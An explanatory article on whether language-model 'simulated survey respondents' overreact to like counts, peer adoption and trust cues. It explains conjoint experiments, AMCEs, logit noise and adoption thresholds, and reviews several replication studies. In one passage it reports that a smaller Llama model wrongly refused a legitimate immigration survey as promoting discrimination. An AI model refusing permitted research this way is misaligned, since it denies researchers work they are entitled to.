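# Over-responsiveness of simulated survey respondents to popularity and trust cues

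## Simulated respondents, and how popularity and trust cues affect people

A simulated respondent is a large language model instructed to answer a survey as a particular person would. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on an enormous amount of earlier writing. Given a description of a person and a multiple-choice question, the model returns an answer, and a few thousand descriptions produce results that look like a poll's. Academics tend to call this silicon sampling, and companies sell it under names like synthetic panels and AI twins.

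Several experiments have given simulated respondents and people the same choices. In some of them, the simulated respondents reacted more strongly than people did to signs that something is popular or comes from a trusted source. How much this matters depends on what the simulations are for and on how strongly people react to such signs, which is not fully settled.

### Persona prompts

The text that tells the model whom to impersonate is the persona prompt. Most are short and list the sort of facts a pollster collects anyway: age, sex, education, income, politics. Here is an invented one, with a survey question attached:

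> You are a 46-year-old woman living in a suburb in Ohio. You finished high school and took some college classes. Your household earns about $58,000 a year, and you usually vote Republican. Two news posts appear in your feed. Post A is about repairs to a local bridge and has 1,200 likes. Post B is about a new clinic for veterans and has 9 likes. Which would you rather read? Reply with A or B only.

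To see what effect the likes have, a researcher can send the same text again with the two numbers swapped. The prompt contains nothing about how this woman feels about bridges or likes, so the model has to infer this from what its training text associates with people who fit her description. The method assumes that those associations are good enough.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, used prompts of this kind to simulate 9,249 people who had answered a 2012 American survey on the arts. They turned each person's demographic details into a few sentences and asked three models from early 2025 which of 17 kinds of music that person liked. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they drew 60 answers for every person, 554,940 in all. The simulated listeners liked more genres than the real ones did, and the links between tastes were badly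 distorted.

Ma and colleagues copied their personas from real people, so every simulated answer can be compared with a human one. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* describes an earlier test with the same design, in which ChatGPT 3.5 took on the traits of respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Study and rated feelings towards social and political groups.

A persona can also be much richer than a paragraph. At the far end is the "digital twin", a simulation of one actual individual built from that individual's own words or answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset made for this purpose, with the answers of more than 2,000 people to more than 500 questions. The best-known twins came from Park and colleagues, who put long interview transcripts into the prompt for each of about a thousand Americans. Their simulations matched the participants' survey answers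 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. (People are not perfectly consistent, so that is a fairer yardstick than a raw match.)

Even so, simulated respondents tend to give similar answers. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Position*, a review that is mostly optimistic about the method. In the game they describe, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one point less than their opponent. People's requests were spread widely over the range, with a median of 17, while the models nearly always asked for 19 or 20.

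### Who uses simulated audiences, and why

A simulated audience is a set of simulated respondents used to predict how a public will react to a message, a product or a policy. Its main attraction is that it costs less than surveying people. Tewari, in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, cites a provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, at a time when fewer people respond to surveys. Researchers can also ask a model about two hundred individual songs, whereas a human panel would get bored after a dozen genres. Anthis and colleagues add that researchers could use simulations to pilot studies on people and to explore situations that no living sample can be put in, such as historical ones.

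In July 2026 the startup Simile raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion to build AI twins that companies survey in place of ordinary market research (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). The president of Aaru, a rival, claims that its system predicts outcomes better than human survey data does (Roytburg, 2026, *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*). The established survey firms Qualtrics and Verasight have experimental synthetic panels. Political campaigns are also interested. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, would let a party use simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming but never to decide on something like an alliance, partly because, he says, the models imitate average behaviour well and outliers poorly (interviewed in Karpas, 2026, *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*).

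Published tests disagree about how well simulations predict human responses. Anthis and colleagues cite a test by Hewitt and colleagues on 70 American survey experiments, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' effects after an adjustment for measurement error. The consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs compared synthetic consumers with 9,300 human respondents from 57 product surveys and reported about 90% of human reliability. However, Popular AI (2026), in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*, points out that the human answers were also hypothetical and involved no purchases. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center found that digital twins estimated the public mood poorly and were wrong especially often for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.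 Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a comparison with 996 Americans, conducted by researchers who would keep simulation for exploratory work.

None of these scores establishes how simulated respondents react to a particular cue. A panel can get the average opinion right while reacting far too strongly to one feature of the question. A score based on correlation also can't detect errors in overall scale, because doubling every predicted effect leaves the correlation unchanged. A model could therefore rank a list of advertising messages correctly and still predict twice the response that each will get.

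### Popularity cues and trust cues

A popularity cue is information about how many others like, buy, support or use something, such as the like counts in the invented prompt or the share of a person's friends who have installed an app. A trust cue is information about who backs a claim or product, such as an expert's endorsement, the name of a known news outlet, or a label that rates a source's credibility. Some cues are both, such as "Nine out of ten dentists recommend it," which combines a head count with an appeal to expertise.

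Psychologists usually give two reasons why people follow popularity and trust cues. One is that others may know something they don't. If a thousand people have liked an article, perhaps some of them checked it, and a cardiologist who recommends a pill presumably knows more about it than the patient does. Following these cues is often a sensible way to save effort, but relying on popularity assumes that the thousand people judged independently. If most of them copied each other or were fake accounts, their likes are much weaker evidence than they seem.

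The other reason is that people want to fit in. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same plainly wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time. In the classic experiment on trust cues, from 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people identical articles under the names of either credible or less credible authors. Opinions shifted further towards the article when the author was credible, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later.

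A person who fills in an anonymous survey alone has little to gain socially from fitting in with 1,200 strangers, so the effects of popularity in survey experiments probably come more from the first reason. Those effects may well be smaller than in a real social setting, where both reasons apply.

### How strongly people react

Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, analysed 19 months of play in Fakey, an online game that imitates a Facebook or Twitter feed. Each round contained ten real news articles, five from mainstream outlets and five from sites that fact-checkers and news organisations had flagged as unreliable. Each article appeared with a single figure for its likes and shares, which the game drew at random, up to one million, so it was unrelated to the article. Players earned points for liking or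 sharing the mainstream articles and for sending the unreliable ones to a fact check. Roughly 8,600 players saw about 120,000 articles in total.

Avram and colleagues sorted the displayed figures into bins, each covering numbers about ten times as large as the one before, and compared behaviour across the bins. For unreliable articles, the rank correlation between the displayed figure and the rate of liking and sharing was 0.97. The correlation with the rate of fact-checking was −0.97, so players checked articles less often the more popular they seemed. For mainstream articles, the correlations were weaker, at 0.66 and −0.62.

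A correlation of 0.97 means that liking and sharing rose very regularly as the figure rose, but it doesn't measure how far they rose. A climb from 10% to 11% in even steps would give just as high a correlation as a climb from 10% to 60%. Sorting into bins also averages away the differences between players, which makes any trend look tidier than an individual's behaviour. The trend did remain when the researchers compared each player's behaviour at low, medium and high figures. But the players knew they were in a game about spotting bad news, which may have made them more suspicious than they would normally be on Facebook.

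*Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) is a better source for an effect size in percentage points. It reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. The researchers preregistered it, fixing their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. They showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of made-up Facebook posts each. The posts varied in news outlet, author, political slant of the headline, topic and amount of engagement, and the same headline could appear under different outlets. A highly popular post might have 1,200 likes, 932 comments and 907 shares, and an unpopular one 9, 7 and 8. Half the participants chose the post in each pair that they found more trustworthy, and the other half chose the one they would rather read.

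Popularity had very little effect on participants' choices. They were 3 percentage points more likely to pick a post as the more trustworthy one if it had high rather than low engagement. When they chose what to read, the detectable advantage was for medium engagement over low, at 2 points. Zoizner and colleagues call these effects significant but small and not very consistent.

The outlet mattered much more. Participants trusted a post from an outlet on their own political side (Fox News for Republicans, MSNBC for Democrats) 15 points more than a post from "AI News", a fictitious outlet that they believed published only machine-written stories, and they were 8 points more willing to read it. An outlet from the opposing side did no better than "AI News" on either question. The 15-point figure mixes trust with partisan loyalty and measures both against an outlet that participants disliked,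 so it shouldn't be taken as the effect of trust cues on people in general. It would have been smaller with a more respectable outlet as the baseline.

There is no single correct human weight for a popularity cue or a trust cue, so the two studies can differ without contradicting each other. In one, the like count is among the few things on the screen, and behaviour tracks it closely. In the other, it competes with an outlet's name, an author and a political slant, and has very little effect. Within the second study, the same outlet cue had nearly twice the effect on one question that it had on the other. A simulated panel that shifted by 10 points in response to a like count might therefore be far off in one setting and about right in another.

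### What counts as over-responsiveness

The comparison therefore has to hold the task fixed. Given the same question, the same options and the same versions of the cue, is the cue's effect larger in simulated respondents than in people, and by how much? In symbols, if *p* is the share who choose an option,

excess = [*p*(strong cue) − *p*(weak cue)] in simulated respondents − [*p*(strong cue) − *p*(weak cue)] in people

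A positive excess means that the simulated panel is over-responsive. Suppose that 40% of people would read an article if it had 9 likes and 43% would read it if it had 1,200, while in a simulated panel 35% and 48% would. The effect is 3 points in people and 13 in the panel, so the excess is 10 points. The average over both versions is 41.5% in each group, so comparing only the averages would not reveal the difference.

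The panel's effect is also more than four times the human effect, but such ratios become unstable when the human effect is close to zero, as it often is for like counts. If the human effect had been 1 point, the same panel effect would have been thirteen times as large. The difference in points is usually the safer measure.

The model's task adds another complication. In the cases so far, it impersonates someone. Its answer should match the one that person would give, so any departure from human behaviour is an error, even a more sensible answer. If real shoppers ignore a safety certificate, simulated shoppers should ignore it too.

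Now suppose that a user tells a model to find a kettle for under $40 and order it. The model is choosing on the user's behalf, and nobody has asked it to shop the way people shop. If it leans heavily on a "best seller" badge, a comparison with human shoppers will reveal that it shops differently from them, and leave open whether it shops worse. The user might be delighted to have an assistant that pays more attention to expert reviews than they would have the patience for. (The badge is harder to defend, particularly if sellers learn how to obtain it.)

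Experiments on popularity and trust cues have tested models both as shopping assistants and as simulated respondents. Because the same models are used for both tasks, finding that badges sway a shopping assistant is a reason to suspect that they will also sway a simulated shopper built on the same model. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, because a persona prompt may weaken or strengthen the effect, and finding out which requires running the experiment with the persona.

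## How a conjoint experiment measures the weight of a cue

Popular posts tend to come from well-known outlets and cover subjects people already care about, so someone who opens one may be responding to the outlet, the subject or the like count. A conjoint experiment separates these influences by choosing the features of every option at random. Market researchers have used the method since the early 1970s. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto adapted it for political science in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), and Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues estimate in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2026) that about 14,000 surveys a year now use it.

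### One task

Take a small experiment on social media posts. Each post has three features, called attributes, and each attribute has two possible values, called levels.

| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Repairs to a local bridge | A new clinic for veterans |
| Source | Unfamiliar website | National newspaper |
| Likes | 9 | 1,200 |

For each task, a computer sets every attribute of both posts to one of two values at random, with equal odds. One respondent might see a bridge story from the newspaper with 9 likes next to a clinic story from the unfamiliar website with 1,200 likes. She has to pick the one she would rather read and can't answer "neither", so the format is called a forced choice. Each person typically completes about five tasks, with a new pair of posts each time.

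If she picks the clinic story in her first answer, that could be because of the clinic or the likes. Over several thousand answers, though, the posts with 1,200 likes and the posts with 9 have the same mix of topics and sources, so if respondents choose the posts with 1,200 likes more often, the likes must be responsible. Simpler survey experiments often can't separate effects in this way. Hainmueller and colleagues discuss one in which the researchers changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, so it is unclear which of the three affected people's opinions.

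Pooling the answers assumes that a respondent's choice doesn't depend on the pairs she saw earlier or on which post is on the left. Researchers can check both assumptions by comparing early tasks with late ones and left-hand posts with right-hand ones. With simulated respondents, the first assumption is easy to guarantee because each task can go into a new conversation. The second needs more care because language models sometimes favour an option just for its position or label.

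### Marginal means and the AMCE

The simplest summary of the answers is the marginal mean, the share of posts with a given level that respondents chose:

MM(*a*) = posts with level *a* that respondents chose ÷ all posts with level *a* that they saw

Every task has one winner and one loser, so the average over all posts is 50%. Suppose that respondents chose 53.4% of the posts with 1,200 likes and 46.6% of those with 9. The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the difference between the two:

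AMCE(*a*₁, *a*₀) = MM(*a*₁) − MM(*a*₀) = 53.4% − 46.6% = 6.8 percentage points

Hainmueller and colleagues define the AMCE more carefully, one combination at a time. Fix everything about a post except its likes, and fix everything about its rival. Take the probability that respondents choose the post when it has 1,200 likes and subtract the probability when it has 9. Then average over all the combinations:

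AMCE(*a*₁, *a*₀) = Σ [*P*(chosen | *a*₁, *b*, *c*) − *P*(chosen | *a*₀, *b*, *c*)] × *w*(*b*, *c*)

Here *b* stands for the post's other attributes, *c* for all the attributes of the rival, and *w* for the weight of that combination, usually how often the experiment produces it. If the computer draws every attribute independently, both formulas give the same answer. They can come apart when a researcher bans implausible combinations. (An experiment on immigration, for example, may exclude research scientists who never went to school.)

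The AMCE also depends on the weights *w*. Likes can decide the choice between two posts that are otherwise about equally attractive, but they make little difference when one post is already much more attractive than the other. The AMCE of a like count will therefore be smaller in an experiment where the sources range from a loved newspaper to a hated one than in one where all the sources are obscure.

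Studies also differ in how they define the AMCE. In half of the tasks above, the two posts have the same number of likes, and these ties pull both marginal means towards 50%. Clayton and colleagues prefer to treat the pair as the unit of analysis. When the like counts differ, respondents choose the post with more likes 56.8% of the time and the other post 43.2%, a gap of 13.6 points. This is twice the earlier figure from the same data, and papers may report either one as the AMCE.

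### Part-worths and attribute importance

An AMCE describes shares of choices. Market researchers more often want to know how much each feature is worth to the respondent, and for this they fit a logit model. It assumes that a post's utility is the sum of what its levels contribute, plus a random term:

*U* = part-worth of topic + part-worth of source + part-worth of likes + *ε*

The random term *ε* is the choice noise, meaning whatever influences the choice other than the attributes. If it follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, then the probability of choosing post 1 over post 2 is

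*P*(1) = exp(*V*₁) ÷ [exp(*V*₁) + exp(*V*₂)] = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(*V*₁ − *V*₂))]

where *V* is utility without the noise. The estimation looks for the part-worths that make the observed choices most probable. Because only the difference between the posts matters, one level of each attribute can serve as zero. *Digital Gatekeepers* applies the same logit model to the human data from an immigration experiment by Hainmueller and colleagues and to answers from language models, with the result that both sets of preferences are in the same form. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) is typical of the model-based approach here, in that it assumes respondents choose the profile with the highest utility. The AMCE needs no such assumption.

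The marginal means above would come out of the following part-worths: 0.4 for the clinic over the bridge, 0.8 for the newspaper over the website, and 0.3 for 1,200 likes over 9. Attribute importance expresses each attribute's range as a share of the total:

importance of likes = 0.3 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 20%

The same calculation gives the source an importance of 53% and the topic 27%. Part-worths can also be compared by dividing one by another, which shows that likes are worth three-eighths as much as the newspaper's name. When price is one of the attributes, dividing a part-worth by the utility lost per extra dollar gives the respondent's willingness to pay. If a "best seller" badge adds 0.3 to a kettle's utility and every extra dollar subtracts 0.05, the badge is worth $6. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View* (2026) derives willingness to pay from language models' choices.

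### What less noise does to the numbers

If two posts differ only in their likes and the part-worth for likes is 0.3, a respondent chooses the popular one 57% of the time, 7 points above an even split. Another respondent might have the same tastes but choose more consistently, so that all the part-worths are three times as large. The popular post then has an advantage of 0.9, and this respondent chooses it 71% of the time, 21 points above an even split. Relative to topic and source, likes matter equally to both respondents.

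Compare that with a third respondent, who is as noisy as the first but really does care three times as much about likes.

| Measure | First respondent | All part-worths tripled | Only likes tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-worth of 1,200 likes | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Popular post wins, if otherwise identical | 57% | 71% | 71% |
| AMCE of likes over all pairs | 7 points | 13 points | 20 points |
| Part-worth of likes ÷ part-worth of source | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
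| Attribute importance of likes | 20% | 20% | 43% |

The second and third respondents are indistinguishable on otherwise identical posts. The AMCE separates them a little, because a respondent with a tripled preference for newspapers will often choose a post on that basis, whatever the likes. But the AMCE still nearly doubles for a respondent whose relative tastes haven't changed. Only the ratio and the attribute importance stay the same when the noise falls and change when the taste for likes grows.

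The reason is that utility has no natural unit. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, write it as

*U* = *α*·*x* + *ε*/*σ*

where *x* is the list of attributes, *α* the weights that a person gives them, and *σ* is large when there is little noise. Multiplying everything by *σ* changes none of the person's choices and gives

*U* = (*σα*)·*x* + *ε*

Logit models fix the size of the noise, so what they report is *σα*. If the noise falls to a third, every coefficient triples.

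Some of the noise in people's choices comes from carelessness, and some comes from private reasons that the experiment doesn't measure. A respondent whose brother served in the army may choose the clinic story regardless of its source and likes, and a statistical model with no data on the brother treats that choice as noise. A persona prompt of four or five demographic facts also omits such details, so a simulated panel lacks many of the private reasons that lead real people to choose on something other than the listed attributes. Simulated respondents also don't get tired, and they may give the same answer every time they receive the same question. These differences are good reason to expect larger coefficients from a simulated panel on almost every attribute.

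Whether that makes a panel over-responsive depends on how the panel is used. It does under the definition in percentage points. The second respondent in the table has an excess of almost 7 points, and a publisher who used a panel of such respondents to predict clicks would be wrong by about that much. But the excess would not be evidence that language models are especially responsive to popularity, because showing that requires a measure that doesn't change with the amount of noise.

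Willingness to pay is an attribute's effect divided by the effect of price, so it can be absurdly high for a respondent who barely notices prices. Attribute importance depends on the levels the researcher chose, so likes would probably score higher if the experiment compared 9 with a million instead of 9 with 1,200. Importance is also a share of a total, so if a simulated panel ignores the topic, the importance of likes rises from 20% to 27% even though their part-worth is still 0.3. And because importance is based on a range, which can't be negative, sampling error alone gives some importance to an attribute that has no effect.

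*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) lists earlier failures of simulated consumers. In one of them, a study by Brand and colleagues, GPT-3.5 overstated people's willingness to pay for a projector built into a laptop about threefold. Low noise can't explain that error, because overall noise cancels out of willingness to pay. The same model's estimates for storage and memory were 64–90% of the human figures, and the newer GPT-4o was close to people on the projector.

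With a less convenient set of attributes, noise and taste can be impossible to separate. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* considers the argument that consumers differ largely in noise, which makes all of a person's attribute weights rise or fall together, and offers a model with a parameter for this. Hess and Train object that the parameter also captures anything else that makes weights move together. For instance, some appliance buyers respond strongly to both rebates and cheap financing, which could reflect a taste for good deals.

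The same ambiguity would affect an experiment whose only attributes were likes, star ratings and expert endorsements. If simulated respondents reacted to all of them three times as strongly as people do, their choices might be less noisy, or they might give more weight to other people's opinions in general. The design also needs attributes unrelated to popularity or trust, such as price or topic, for comparison.

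### How noisy people are

Clayton and colleagues measured part of the human noise directly. They reran eight published conjoint experiments with new American participants and repeated each person's first task at the end, with the left and right options swapped. People made the same choice both times in 77% of cases on average (73% to 81% across the eight studies), compared with the 50% expected from random choice. None of the 9,472 respondents across all of their surveys reported noticing that a question had been repeated.

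They model this as swapping. With probability *τ*, a respondent's recorded answer is the opposite of what she prefers. Two answers to the same question agree if neither has been swapped or if both have, so

agreement = (1 − *τ*)² + *τ*² = 1 − 2*τ*(1 − *τ*)

Agreement of 75% implies a *τ* of about 0.15. Swapping can only blur a difference between two levels, and the recorded AMCE comes out as

recorded AMCE = true AMCE × (1 − 2*τ*)

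With *τ* at 0.15, people whose true preferences would produce an effect of 10 points appear to have one of about 7. A simulated panel with exactly the same preferences that gave the same answer every time would show the full 10, so it would look about 1.4 times as responsive as people. An excess of that size on a popularity cue is therefore unsurprising. A larger one may still be partly due to noise, because the woman with the brother in the army gives the same answer twice and so appears perfectly reliable on the repeat test.

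Inattentive panellists also shrink the human effects. If a fifth of a sample clicks at random, every AMCE falls by a fifth. Survey companies know how to screen for inattention, but Clayton and colleagues had already dropped everyone who failed an attention check before they arrived at 77%, and they found little evidence that inattention explains the rest. The difficulty of the task seems a more likely cause. When they asked the same people the same questions a week apart, 80% of conjoint choices stayed the same, compared with 87–97% of answers to ordinary survey questions on similar subjects.

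One of their tests is close to the case of the two posts. Participants chose between news articles that varied only in source and headline, in 48 possible pairings, and then chose again from the same pairs. Agreement was again around 75%, and it didn't vary systematically with the sources or headlines. If that holds generally, swapping shrinks all of a study's AMCEs by the same factor and doesn't change their ratios.

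### Comparing the two samples

The standard way to set up a comparison is to copy each persona from a human participant, as Ma and colleagues did, and to give the model exactly the pairs that the participant saw. Differences in the design or in the make-up of the sample then can't account for a difference in the results. After estimating the AMCEs in each group, researchers have four common ways of comparing them:

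- Sign agreement is the share of attribute levels whose effect has the same direction in both groups.
- The correlation measures whether the levels with large effects in one group also have large effects in the other.
- The root mean squared error, or RMSE, is the typical size of the gap: √[mean of (simulated effect − human effect)²].
- Coverage is the share of simulated effects that fall inside the human 95% confidence intervals.

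Suppose three levels have effects of 2, 5 and −8 points in people, each with a margin of error of 3 points, and a simulated panel doubles them to 4, 10 and −16. The simulated effects have the same signs as the human effects, and their correlation with them is 1. But the RMSE is 5.6 points, larger than the first two human effects, and only one of the three simulated effects falls within the margin of error of the human effect.

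High coverage is harder for a simulation to achieve when the human survey is larger, because larger surveys have narrower confidence intervals. The right target is also below 100%, because if a second group of people of the same size took the survey, only about 83% of their effects would be expected to fall inside the first group's intervals.

None of the four measures shows whether a panel reacts too much or too little. In this example, a panel whose effects were all zero would have the same RMSE as the panel that doubled the human effects. To detect over-responsiveness, a study could also report the slope of the simulated effects against the human ones, which is 2 for the doubled panel and 0 for the panel with no effects.

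### Replications of six political experiments

*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest published comparison of this kind. It covers six well-known conjoint experiments from political science, on immigration, climate migration, global climate agreements, new housing, the effect of a candidate's sex, and women in politics. Some had several versions, such as one with voters and one with legislators, which made 13 setups in total. The study used five models in place of the human participants: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hung and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses but later had to change parts of the plan.

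The example prompt describes one persona, a 35-year-old man in California with a college education, a middle income and centrist politics. The model must choose as he would between two applicants for admission to the United States, who differ in profession, language skills, country of origin and six other attributes. The prompt also includes a lengthy instruction not to refuse, because the smaller Llama model had wrongly treated the immigration survey as an attempt to promote discrimination.

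The simulated respondents did best on the direction of effects. Sign agreement was usually above or close to the 70% that Hung and colleagues had set as a pass mark. The correlation with the human results was high for immigration and climate agreements, but it was sometimes too weak to distinguish from zero in other setups, such as those on the candidate's sex. By comparison, when Clayton and colleagues ran the same six experiments and two others with new human participants, the median correlation with the published effects was 0.9.

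The models predicted the sizes of effects much less accurately than their signs. Hung and colleagues set a limit of 5 percentage points for the RMSE because that is the median effect in a set of 15 highly cited conjoint experiments. The RMSE was often above this limit, so the typical error was often as large as a typical effect. Coverage rarely reached 70%. The gap between signs and sizes was clearest for climate agreements, where almost all the signs were correct but the magnitudes were far off. The RMSE was lower and steadier for immigration than for other topics, but no model got it under 5 points.

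Every model passed one test in every setup, but this is weak evidence that the models respond to likes as people do. Hung and colleagues compared how often each attribute level appeared among the chosen options, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. They set the limit at 0.3. In the experiment with the two posts, 53% of the posts that people chose had 1,200 likes. A panel that always picked the more popular post when the counts differed would reach 75%. That panel would be as over-responsive to likes as possible, yet it would easily pass, because the distance between the two distributions is only 0.16.

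None of the five models, in any setup, matched individual people's choices well enough to reach the pass mark of 0.7 on the F1 score. For a choice between two options, this score is roughly the share of choices that the model gets right. Noise in people's answers limits how well any simulation can score, but the limit is well above 0.7. With a swapping rate of 15%, a simulation that knew everyone's true preferences would still match 85% of their recorded choices.

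The models reproduced effects within subgroups, such as Republicans or homeowners, less accurately than overall effects. In the housing study, the correlation for some of these comparisons was usually negative, although the original data lack the order and pairing of the options, which may have hurt the simulation. In most runs, the models also failed to reproduce how people combine attributes when they choose. This could matter a good deal for cues, since likes may count for more when the source is unfamiliar. A simulated panel can have the correct average effect for likes and still miss this difference.

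The results also depended on which model Hung and colleagues used. For many effects, the five models differed by more than sampling error would explain, and none was best throughout. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, usually made little difference. A company that tests its panel with one model therefore can't rely on those results after switching to another.

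Other designs give similar results. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, simulated a survey experiment in which people rated how accurate something was from 0 to 10 instead of making conjoint choices. The models matched the direction of several human effects, but not consistently their size. Models can also get the direction wrong. Tigre and Souto cite a test in which ChatGPT 3.5 took on the traits of American election-survey respondents. In that test, 48% of the regression coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

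None of the six experiments tested like counts, shares of friends or expert endorsements. They show that the size of simulated effects in conjoint experiments can be badly wrong. This makes over-responsiveness to popularity plausible, but simulated respondents could just as easily under-respond to a particular cue.

The models were also several generations old by the time the paper appeared in September 2026, partly by choice. Hung and colleagues had a grant of £1,000 and wanted to test what an ordinary researcher could afford. They also avoided models that reason at length before answering, because they suspected that these would deduce an answer where a person would simply react. That suspicion is reasonable but may be wrong. *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) simulated the heating choices of 561 people in the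 UK. The one reasoning model it tested, DeepSeek-R1, did better than the three others, predicting 77% of individual choices among three options. Predictions improved most when the prompt included the person's own earlier choices, which the personas of Hung and colleagues didn't include.

The models' training text probably included the six political experiments. Hung and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because memorized results should have pulled the simulated answers towards the human ones, and they were still far off. That seems right for the sizes of the effects, but memorization is a more serious concern for their signs. A summary of a paper usually includes which kinds of immigrant or candidate people preferred but seldom by how many points, so a model that had memorized only the summary would produce roughly the pattern that Hung and colleagues found. Wang and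 colleagues avoided the problem by using survey data that nobody had published yet.

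## Peer adoption and like counts in conjoint experiments run on both people and models

Two other comparisons of people and models included popularity cues, unlike the experiments that Hung and colleagues repeated. One showed respondents what share of their peers already supported a policy or used an app, and the other showed them how many likes a news article had. Simulated respondents usually gave the cue much more weight than people did, although one of the newer models did not.

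### Energy policies and messaging apps

The comparison on peers builds on two experiments with human participants. In *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024) studied how many of a person's contacts must adopt something before that person does too. They recruited 296 people for an experiment on energy policies and 300 for one on messaging apps.

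The energy policies concerned carbon capture, which keeps carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere by trapping and storing it. Participants looked at a few invented policies and picked the one they would support. The policies differed in policy instrument, cost, starting date, required distance from residential areas and the list of endorsers, which is a trust cue. Each policy also came with a popularity cue, the percentage of the participant's peers who supported it. The apps differed in accessibility, login method, how far users could customize them and whether they had video calls. The popularity cue for each app was the percentage of the participant's friends who already used it.

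In both experiments, participants could also choose none of the options. A forced choice shows which of two policies someone prefers, but not whether they dislike both. Someone who keeps choosing "none" evidently prefers the status quo, and the statistical model can estimate a utility for it.

People have different reasons to care about their peers in the two tasks. A messaging app is nearly useless to someone whose friends don't have it, so even a person who doesn't care about trends should pay attention to the percentage of peers who use it. Peer support for a carbon capture policy doesn't change what the policy costs or how close the equipment will be to a respondent's home. It might suggest that the policy is good, but a respondent who gives it a lot of weight is reacting more to popularity than to any practical benefit.

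Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, gave both tasks to GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5 mini. They compared the models with 277 people on one task and 284 on the other, and paired each persona with one of these participants.

### The adoption threshold

Both research groups summarize each respondent with an adoption threshold, the smallest share of others who must have adopted something before this person adopts it. The idea comes from research on how behaviours spread through social networks. Earlier researchers usually estimated thresholds from historical records by checking how many of a person's contacts had already adopted something when the person did. These records don't show what share would have persuaded someone who never adopted, and a smaller share might have been enough for someone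 who did.

Tanase and colleagues calculate the threshold from part-worths instead. Suppose that a policy's attributes are worth *A* to a respondent, that a share *s* of her peers support it, and that each unit of *s* adds *γ* to its utility. Keeping the status quo is worth *U*₀. She supports the policy if

*A* + *γs* > *U*₀

Subtracting *A* from both sides and dividing by *γ*, which has to be positive, gives *s* > (*U*₀ − *A*) ÷ *γ*. The threshold is therefore

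threshold = (status-quo utility − attribute utility) ÷ weight on the social signal

The top of the fraction is the gap that peers have to make up. If the gap is 0.6 and the weight is 1, the respondent needs 60% of her peers to support the policy. If the weight is 2, each supporter counts for twice as much and 30% is enough.

Some respondents would make the same decision whatever their peers did. If the attributes alone make a policy better than the status quo, the formula gives a negative number, and Tanase and colleagues set the threshold to 0. If even unanimous support wouldn't close the gap, the formula gives a number above 1, and they set the threshold to 1. Peers can change a respondent's decision only when the gap is positive but smaller than the weight.

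This was true of 61% of the pairs of a person and an app, but only 20% of the pairs of a person and an energy policy. Most participants supported or opposed one of the policies regardless of what their peers thought. The people who serve as the benchmark in the energy task therefore mostly formed their opinions independently of their peers.

The formula assumes that every extra percentage point of peers is worth the same, so going from 5% to 15% counts for as much as going from 45% to 55%. To test the thresholds, Tanase and colleagues held back some of each participant's choices and predicted them from thresholds estimated on the rest. In both experiments, these predictions were clearly better than those from random thresholds. This is a fairly weak test, though, because a prediction based only on how much a participant liked each policy might also have beaten random thresholds, especially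 in the energy task.

### Why noise cancels, and what the threshold leaves out

In a logit model, lower choice noise multiplies all of a respondent's coefficients by the same factor *σ*, which drops out of the threshold:

(*σU*₀ − *σA*) ÷ *σγ* = (*U*₀ − *A*) ÷ *γ*

A simulated panel therefore can't get a lower threshold just by answering more consistently than people do, provided that the lower noise affects all the coefficients equally. But a low threshold doesn't necessarily mean a strong reaction to peers, as the invented respondents below show.

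| Respondent | Gap | Weight on peers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 1 | 60% |
| Cares twice as much about peers | 0.6 | 2 | 30% |
| Likes the policy more to begin with | 0.3 | 1 | 30% |
| Same tastes, half the noise | 1.2 | 2 | 60% |

The respondents in the second and third rows have the same threshold, but only the one in the second row is more responsive to popularity. A model that was reluctant to answer "none of these" would look like the third row. Researchers who find low thresholds in simulated respondents therefore also need a separate measure of how much weight those respondents give to their peers, such as attribute importance.

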